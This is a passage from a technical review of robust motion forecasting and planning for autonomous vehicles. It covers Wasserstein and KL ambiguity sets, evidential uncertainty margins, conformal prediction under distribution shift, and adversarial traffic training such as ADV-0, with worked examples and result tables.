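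Certificates for single scenes can give a guarantee for a whole distribution. Suppose a forecaster remains safe in 95% of test scenes under any alteration of up to 0.5 m, and an adversary's average squared alteration is at most 0.01 m². The adversary can alter at most 4% of scenes by more than 0.5 m, since altering 4% by exactly 0.5 m already reaches its limit (0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01). The forecaster therefore remains safe in at least 91% of scenes (95% − 4%) under any shift in this Wasserstein set. The guarantee covers only changes to the observed tracks and assumes the recorded futures stay the same.

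### Forecasters trained with DRO itself

Group DRO, CVaR over scenes and Wasserstein DRO would be natural ways to train a forecaster for unfamiliar driving. The game approximates Wasserstein DRO with a small network, and RAP applies CVaR to the possible futures of one scene. Neither gives more weight to the scenes or places where a forecaster does worst.

A keyword search of arXiv for motion forecasters trained with DRO or group DRO returned seven papers, all on planning, control or theory. The search did not cover CVaR or Wasserstein training separately, so such a forecaster may well exist. But other researchers describe a similar pattern, and *Distributionally Robust Safe Motion Planning with Contextual Information* adds that neural forecasters provide no rigorous guarantee on the probability of a collision.

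Engineers could run a basic experiment with existing methods. Argoverse 2 covers six cities, so they could treat five as groups, train the same forecaster with ordinary training and with group DRO, and test both versions on the sixth. Group DRO would probably need strong regularisation, as it did in Sagawa and colleagues' tests. Repeating the experiment with each city held out in turn would show whether reducing error in the worst training city also helps in a new one.

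In robotics, most DRO research instead makes the vehicle's decisions more cautious to allow for possible forecast errors. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) lists planning and control as the uses of DRO in autonomous systems. For example, *Interactive Trajectory Planning with Learning-based Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control* (2026) places the ambiguity set in the planner's objective and safety constraints.

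## Can the planner protect the vehicle when the forecast distribution is wrong?

A planner can guard against some wrong forecasts, without any change to the forecaster, by choosing a path that stays safe under the worst distribution within a set radius of the forecast. The vehicle then keeps larger gaps, but this protects it only if the true distribution lies within that radius. Too large a radius also causes failures. In one simulation, the most cautious planner was in a collision or off the road 24% of the time, compared with 22% for a planner that ignored distribution shift and 16% for one that widened its margins only around vehicles behaving unexpectedly. Other researchers train the planner against simulated drivers that try to make it fail, which reduced crashes by a quarter in one set of tests.

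### A fixed allowance for error

*Distributionally Robust Risk Map for Learning-Based Motion Planning and Control* (Hakobyan and Yang, 2021) applies worst-case planning to a robot among moving obstacles. The robot uses Gaussian process regression to learn from an obstacle's recent actions and predict a bell curve for its position at each future step. These forecasts are poor when the obstacle suddenly changes heading, so the planner considers every distribution within a Wasserstein distance θ of the bell curve. For each place the robot could go, it computes the worst-case CVaR (the average loss over the worst outcomes) across these distributions, and it avoids places where this risk is too high.

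A gap to another car shows the effect of θ. Suppose the forecast puts the rear bumper of the car ahead 20 m away in three seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.3 m. A planner that must stay clear of the average of the nearest 10% of positions needs a margin of 1.755 × 0.3 = 0.53 m. An adversary does the most harm by moving only that nearest tenth closer. Hakobyan and Yang's version of the distance averages squared movements, so the adversary can move that tenth by d metres, where

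$$0.1\,d^2=\theta^2,\qquad d\approx 3.2\,\theta.$$

A radius of 0.1 m adds 0.32 m to the margin, and a radius of 0.5 m adds 1.6 m.

The exact risk calculation is too slow to repeat while driving, so Hakobyan and Yang train a neural network to approximate it. The protection is weaker wherever that network underestimates the risk. A fixed θ also adds the same margin on a familiar straight road as at a junction unlike any in the training data.

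### A network that sets the size of the margin

Ham and Ahn (2025), in *DRO-EDL-MPC*, let the network's own uncertainty set the size of the ambiguity set. For each coordinate of an obstacle's position, the network outputs four numbers, γ, λ, α and β, instead of a single estimate. The predicted position is γ, and the other three numbers give two kinds of uncertainty:

$$\text{spread of positions}=\frac{\beta}{\alpha-1},\qquad \text{uncertainty about the mean}=\frac{\beta}{\lambda(\alpha-1)}.$$

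The first variance measures noise that more training data would not remove. The second measures uncertainty from what the network has not learned, and λ acts roughly like the number of examples behind the estimate. If β = 0.18, α = 3 and λ = 9, the standard deviation is 0.3 m for positions and 0.1 m for their mean. If λ falls to 0.25, the standard deviation of the mean rises to 0.6 m.

The four numbers define a probability distribution over possible means and variances. The ambiguity set contains every bell curve whose mean and variance lie in the region that holds 90% of this probability. Ham and Ahn then draw a rectangle around that region, which makes the worst case easy to find. If the ego vehicle is far enough away, the worst bell curve has the nearest mean and the largest spread, so the planner needs a margin of

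$$h=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\min}}{2}+1.755\,\sigma_{\max}.$$

Here μ is the mean, σ is the standard deviation, and 1.755 is the factor for the worst 10% of outcomes. The table applies the formula to the car 20 m ahead.

| Possible means | Largest standard deviation | Margin | Furthest point for the ego vehicle's front |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.8 to 20.2 m | 0.3 m | 0.7 m | 19.3 m |
| 19.5 to 20.5 m | 0.6 m | 1.6 m | 18.4 m |
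| 19 to 21 m | 1.0 m | 2.8 m | 17.2 m |
| 18 to 22 m | 1.5 m | 4.6 m | 15.4 m |

The planner enlarges the obstacle by this margin and otherwise plans as usual. In two dimensions, a further simplification increases the obstacle's radius by 41% even when the network's predicted uncertainty is zero.

Ham and Ahn tested the method in the CARLA simulator with a network trained to detect cars from camera and lidar data. The obstacle was a car in the familiar case and a motorcycle in the unfamiliar case, which also placed the lidar at a different height. The table shows how many of the 100 runs reached the destination and how many ended in a collision, and the remaining runs did neither.

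| Safety rule | Familiar: arrived | Familiar: collided | Unfamiliar: arrived | Unfamiliar: collided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single estimated position | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| CVaR without an ambiguity set | 93% | 0% | 72% | 28% |
| CVaR with a fixed Wasserstein set | 29% | 0% | 65% | 2% |
| CVaR with a set sized by the network | 100% | 0% | 95% | 2% |

Both ambiguity sets prevented nearly all collisions with the motorcycle, but the fixed set often left the vehicle without a usable path. Ham and Ahn attribute this partly to a numerical approximation in that method. They also tested only one fixed radius, and a smaller one might have let more vehicles arrive.

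The test used only stationary obstacles, so it did not involve a trajectory forecaster. Ham and Ahn leave moving road users to future work. A single Gaussian would represent their motion poorly, because a road user may have several distinct possible paths. The planner would need an ambiguity set around each predicted path and would also have to allow for errors in the paths' probabilities.

The mathematics guarantees that the worst-case risk stays within the limit for every distribution in the set, but the true distribution may be outside the set, because the set's size comes from the same network that may be wrong. In the first row of the gap table, the network's uncertainty is low and the margin is 0.7 m. If the car ahead brakes and its bumper is at 17 m instead of 20 m, a vehicle that uses all the space up to 19.3 m will hit it. The motorcycle test is encouraging because the network's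 uncertainty was higher there, but it covers only one kind of unfamiliar object.

### Forecasts that depend on the ego vehicle's plan

An ambiguity set can also be centred on the wrong forecast. In the earlier merging example, the car behind usually yielded if the ego vehicle moved over but seldom if the ego vehicle waited. A set centred on an average of the two cases would have the wrong centre for both plans.

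The planner in *Distributionally Robust Safe Motion Planning with Contextual Information* moves the centre of the set with the ego vehicle's plan. It forecasts the other car's position as a weighted average of positions in past data:

$$\hat p(z)=\sum_{j}\beta_j(z)\,\hat p_j$$

Here z contains both cars' current positions and the ego vehicle's planned movements, and the weight $\beta_j(z)$ depends on how closely past situation j resembles z. Because the forecast is an explicit function of the plan, the planner can optimise the plan and the forecast together. Two reasons for avoiding neural forecasters here are that they have no such simple formula and that research on their robustness to distribution shift is lacking.

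The ambiguity set contains all distributions within a certain maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) of the forecast, a distance that compares averages of many smooth functions under two distributions. For N independent samples and a common type of kernel, the distance between the sample and the true distribution is, with 95% probability, at most

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt N}+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln 20}{N}}.$$

This radius is 0.34 for 100 samples and 0.034 for 10,000, on a scale with a maximum of about 1.4. Unlike the Wasserstein radius, it shrinks at the same rate as samples are added, however many numbers each sample contains. But the bound covers only the error from having too few samples of the same traffic, so the behavior of drivers in a new city could lie far outside it. The bound also applies to an ordinary sample, whereas the planner's forecast is a weighted average over different situations.

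The paper reports that its planner had fewer collisions than planners that lack the context, the ambiguity set or both. Its training data came from a simulation in which the other car always tried to avoid the ego vehicle. A planner trained on such data may act as if other drivers will make way, and the ambiguity set would have to be large to include a driver who doesn't.

### Margins from past errors

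Conformal prediction sets the margin from errors that the forecaster has actually made, so it does not rely on the network's reported uncertainty. An engineer runs the forecaster on K calibration scenes kept out of its training, sorts the K errors, and takes the one at position ⌈(K+1)(1−δ)⌉, where δ is the accepted failure rate. With 99 scenes and δ = 0.2, this is the 80th smallest error. If C is its size, the error R in a new scene satisfies

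$$P(R\le C)\ge 1-\delta.$$

The planner then keeps the ego vehicle out of a circle of radius C around each forecast. The guarantee holds for any forecaster and any distribution of errors if the new scene and the calibration scenes are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The guarantee is also an average over scenes. If nine scenes in ten are on straight roads and the rest are at roundabouts, the circle could contain the true position 85% of the time on straight roads and only 35% of the time at roundabouts, and the overall rate would still be 80%.

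A new city breaks exchangeability, and so does a planner that changes how other drivers behave. Prashar (2024), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for Adaptive Motion Planning Among Interactive Agents*, uses an extension that tolerates a limited shift. Suppose the circle contains a share β of calibration errors, and the new error distribution has a KL divergence of at most ε from the old one. The worst possible coverage is then the smallest z for which

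$$z\ln\frac{z}{\beta}+(1-z)\ln\frac{1-z}{1-\beta}\le\varepsilon.$$

To keep z at 80%, the planner must start from a larger β. The table shows how much larger, ignoring a small correction for the number of scenes. The last column assumes that errors follow half of a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 m.

| KL bound ε | Calibration errors inside the circle | Radius of the circle |
|---|---|---|
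| 0 | 80% | 1.3 m |
| 0.04 | 90% | 1.6 m |
| 0.14 | 95% | 2.0 m |
| 0.43 | 99% | 2.6 m |

With 99 calibration scenes, the method can produce a finite circle that satisfies the guarantee only if the bound is about 0.43 or less.

The planner has to know ε, but it sees only a few recent errors for each car. Prashar's method first checks whether a car's latest measurable error exceeds a threshold. If it does, the method assumes that errors near the ego vehicle are larger than the calibration errors R by a factor that depends on the distance d:

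$$R_{\text{new}}=\frac{R}{1-0.2\,e^{-d^2/128}}$$

The assumed formula enlarges errors by 25% at zero distance, 14% at 8 m and 1% at 20 m. The method estimates the KL divergence between the enlarged and original errors and uses it to widen the circle. The car's actual behaviour triggers this step but does not affect the estimate, which depends only on the distance and the formula. A driver who reacts far more strongly than the formula allows would therefore get much the same circle as one who barely reacts.

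Prashar tested the planner in a simulator with learned traffic, starting from nuScenes scenes and changing other vehicles' speeds by up to 20%. Prashar intended these changes to create more interaction, but they were not reactions to the ego vehicle. The target was for the circle to contain 80% of errors. "Failure" is the share of time the ego vehicle spent in a collision or off the road.

| Planner | Errors inside the circle | Average circle size | Average closest distance | Failure |
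|---|---|---|---|---|
| No allowance for shift | 70% | 0.50 m | 0.27 m | 22% |
| Wider circles for unexpected behaviour | 77% | 0.52 m | 0.39 m | 16% |
| Widest circles at all times | 93% | 0.73 m | 0.43 m | 24% |

The adaptive planner failed least often, but it missed its 80% target, so the assumed ε was probably too small. The most cautious planner easily met the target but failed most often. When there were cars on both sides, its wide circles blocked every path, and the planner often left the road.

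The guarantee also doesn't cover cases where no safe path exists. To avoid getting stuck, all three planners could break the distance rule for a penalty, and the adaptive planner had a violation rate of 20%. Some violations came from errors in how the simulator drew the vehicles' orientation. Prashar suggests replacing the KL bound with a Wasserstein one to allow for larger shifts.

### Training the planner against hostile traffic

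All these methods add protection while the vehicle drives. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) instead trains the driving policy in advance, against an attacker that controls a nearby vehicle. The method, ADV-0, treats training as a zero-sum game in which the policy's objective is to maximise its reward for progress, safety and comfort, and the attacker's objective is to minimise that reward.

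An unrestricted attacker would simply ram the ego vehicle. ADV-0 therefore limits the KL divergence between the attacker's distribution of paths and that of a model of natural traffic. If J(Y) is the policy's reward when the other car follows path Y, the best attacker within the limit is

$$P_{\text{attack}}(Y)\;\propto\;P_{\text{natural}}(Y)\,e^{-J(Y)/\tau}.$$

This applies the exponential reweighting that a KL set produces to the possible futures of one scene. A lower temperature τ corresponds to a larger radius for the set. Suppose a neighbouring car can keep its lane, merge slowly or cut in sharply, and the policy's rewards in those futures are 50, 40 and 10.

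| | Keeps its lane | Merges slowly | Cuts in sharply | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural traffic | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0 |
| Attacker, τ = 10 | 53% | 14% | 32% | 0.9 |
| Attacker, τ = 5 | 3% | 2% | 95% | 4.2 |

A traffic model proposes several paths, and ADV-0 estimates the reward for each by comparing it with paths the policy recently drove. The traffic model then learns to produce the more harmful paths more often, with a penalty for moving away from its original version. The policy trains against the new traffic, and the two steps repeat, so the attacks keep up with the policy's changing weaknesses. The reward estimates had a correlation of 0.77 with rewards from full simulation, which is good enough to find hard cases, but they can miss the worst one.

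The policies drove in a simulator built from Waymo recordings. The table gives the share of runs with a crash, averaged over six reinforcement-learning algorithms. The last column also averages over five kinds of traffic: recorded traffic and four kinds of attack.

| Training | Recorded traffic | ADV-0's attacks | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 20.9% | 37.4% | 32.0% |
| CAT, an earlier adversarial method | 18.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
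| ADV-0 with a fixed traffic model | 16.7% | 31.7% | 25.8% |
| ADV-0 | 15.9% | 28.9% | 24.0% |

ADV-0 keeps its advantage when the test against its own attacks is excluded, with an average crash rate of 22.8%, compared with 30.7% for training on recorded traffic. Most of the gain came from choosing harmful paths with a fixed traffic model, and letting the traffic model learn added less than two points. Average route completion also rose from 64% to 71%, so the policies were not avoiding crashes by standing still. However, their crash rate in recorded traffic was 16%, so they are far from deployable.

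On dangerous or rare scenes selected from the Waymo recordings, ADV-0 reduced the near-miss rate with reacting traffic from 90% to 63%. This is better evidence than success against generated attacks, although the scenes still come from the dataset that the simulator uses. ADV-0 also reduced the crash rates of two existing neural planners, from 36% to 26% for PlanTF, which scores several candidate paths, and from 40% to 31% for SMART, which generates a path piece by piece.

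The attacker's strength needed tuning, like the radius of an ambiguity set. A temperature near zero made the attacker so aggressive that the policy learned less, and a temperature of 5 made the attacks close to random. The best tested value was 0.1, on the paper's reward scale.

The paper also proves a lower bound on the policy's reward in real traffic. The bound equals the reward under attack minus

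$$\frac{\sqrt2\,\gamma V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}},$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the maximum value, γ is the discount on future rewards, and KL measures how far the attacker has moved from natural traffic. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, even a divergence of 0.0001 subtracts 1.4 times $V_{\max}$, so the bound says almost nothing about any attack strong enough to matter. It also assumes that real traffic lies within the allowed distance of the traffic model. A new city may not, so the crash rates are more informative than the theorem.

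### Turning the traffic model into the attacker

A planner may face more than one difficult driver at a time. *World Models as Adversaries* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2026) starts with a network that predicts how all the surrounding road users will move, then adds a label that marks which of them should behave as attackers. The same network can therefore generate both ordinary and hostile traffic, using the same set of possible movements.

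Limiting the number of attackers keeps the traffic plausible. The method selects one main attacker and adds a partner only if the pair is likely to do more harm. It measures each attacker's contribution by how much the planner's score would rise if that attacker drove normally. Suppose the planner scores 10 in normal traffic, 6 if only car A attacks, 9 if only car B attacks, and 2 if both do. Switching A back to normal would raise the score from 2 to 9, so A's contribution is 7. By the same calculation, B's is 4, although B alone lowers the score by only 1. Each attacker's training reward combines its own contribution with the pair's total effect, a drop of 8.

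The new planner then trains against the finished attacker. Its objective compares its score with the original planner's under the same attack and gives more weight to the cases where it does worst by comparison, so a crash that neither planner could avoid has little effect on training. A further constraint keeps the new planner close to the original so that it doesn't become overcautious in normal traffic.

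Nie and colleagues freeze the attacker while the planner trains because they consider simultaneous training unstable. ADV-0, which shares some of the same researchers, keeps updating the attacker because a fixed one cannot adapt to the planner's new weaknesses. After training, Nie and colleagues' planner may therefore be vulnerable to attacks it would have survived before. Nie and colleagues report competitive results on both ordinary and highly interactive scenes from the nuPlan and InterPlan benchmarks, in closed-loop simulation, where the planner's actions affect what happens next.

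Neither kind of training makes a separate forecaster more accurate, so a conventional planner would still receive the same wrong forecasts, and one trained in simulation might have learned to rely on them. The generated traffic could also help train the forecaster, as long as its hostile drivers resemble real ones. The traffic model generates each movement from the ones before it, so a car's past and future are more consistent with each other than in many attacks on recorded tracks.
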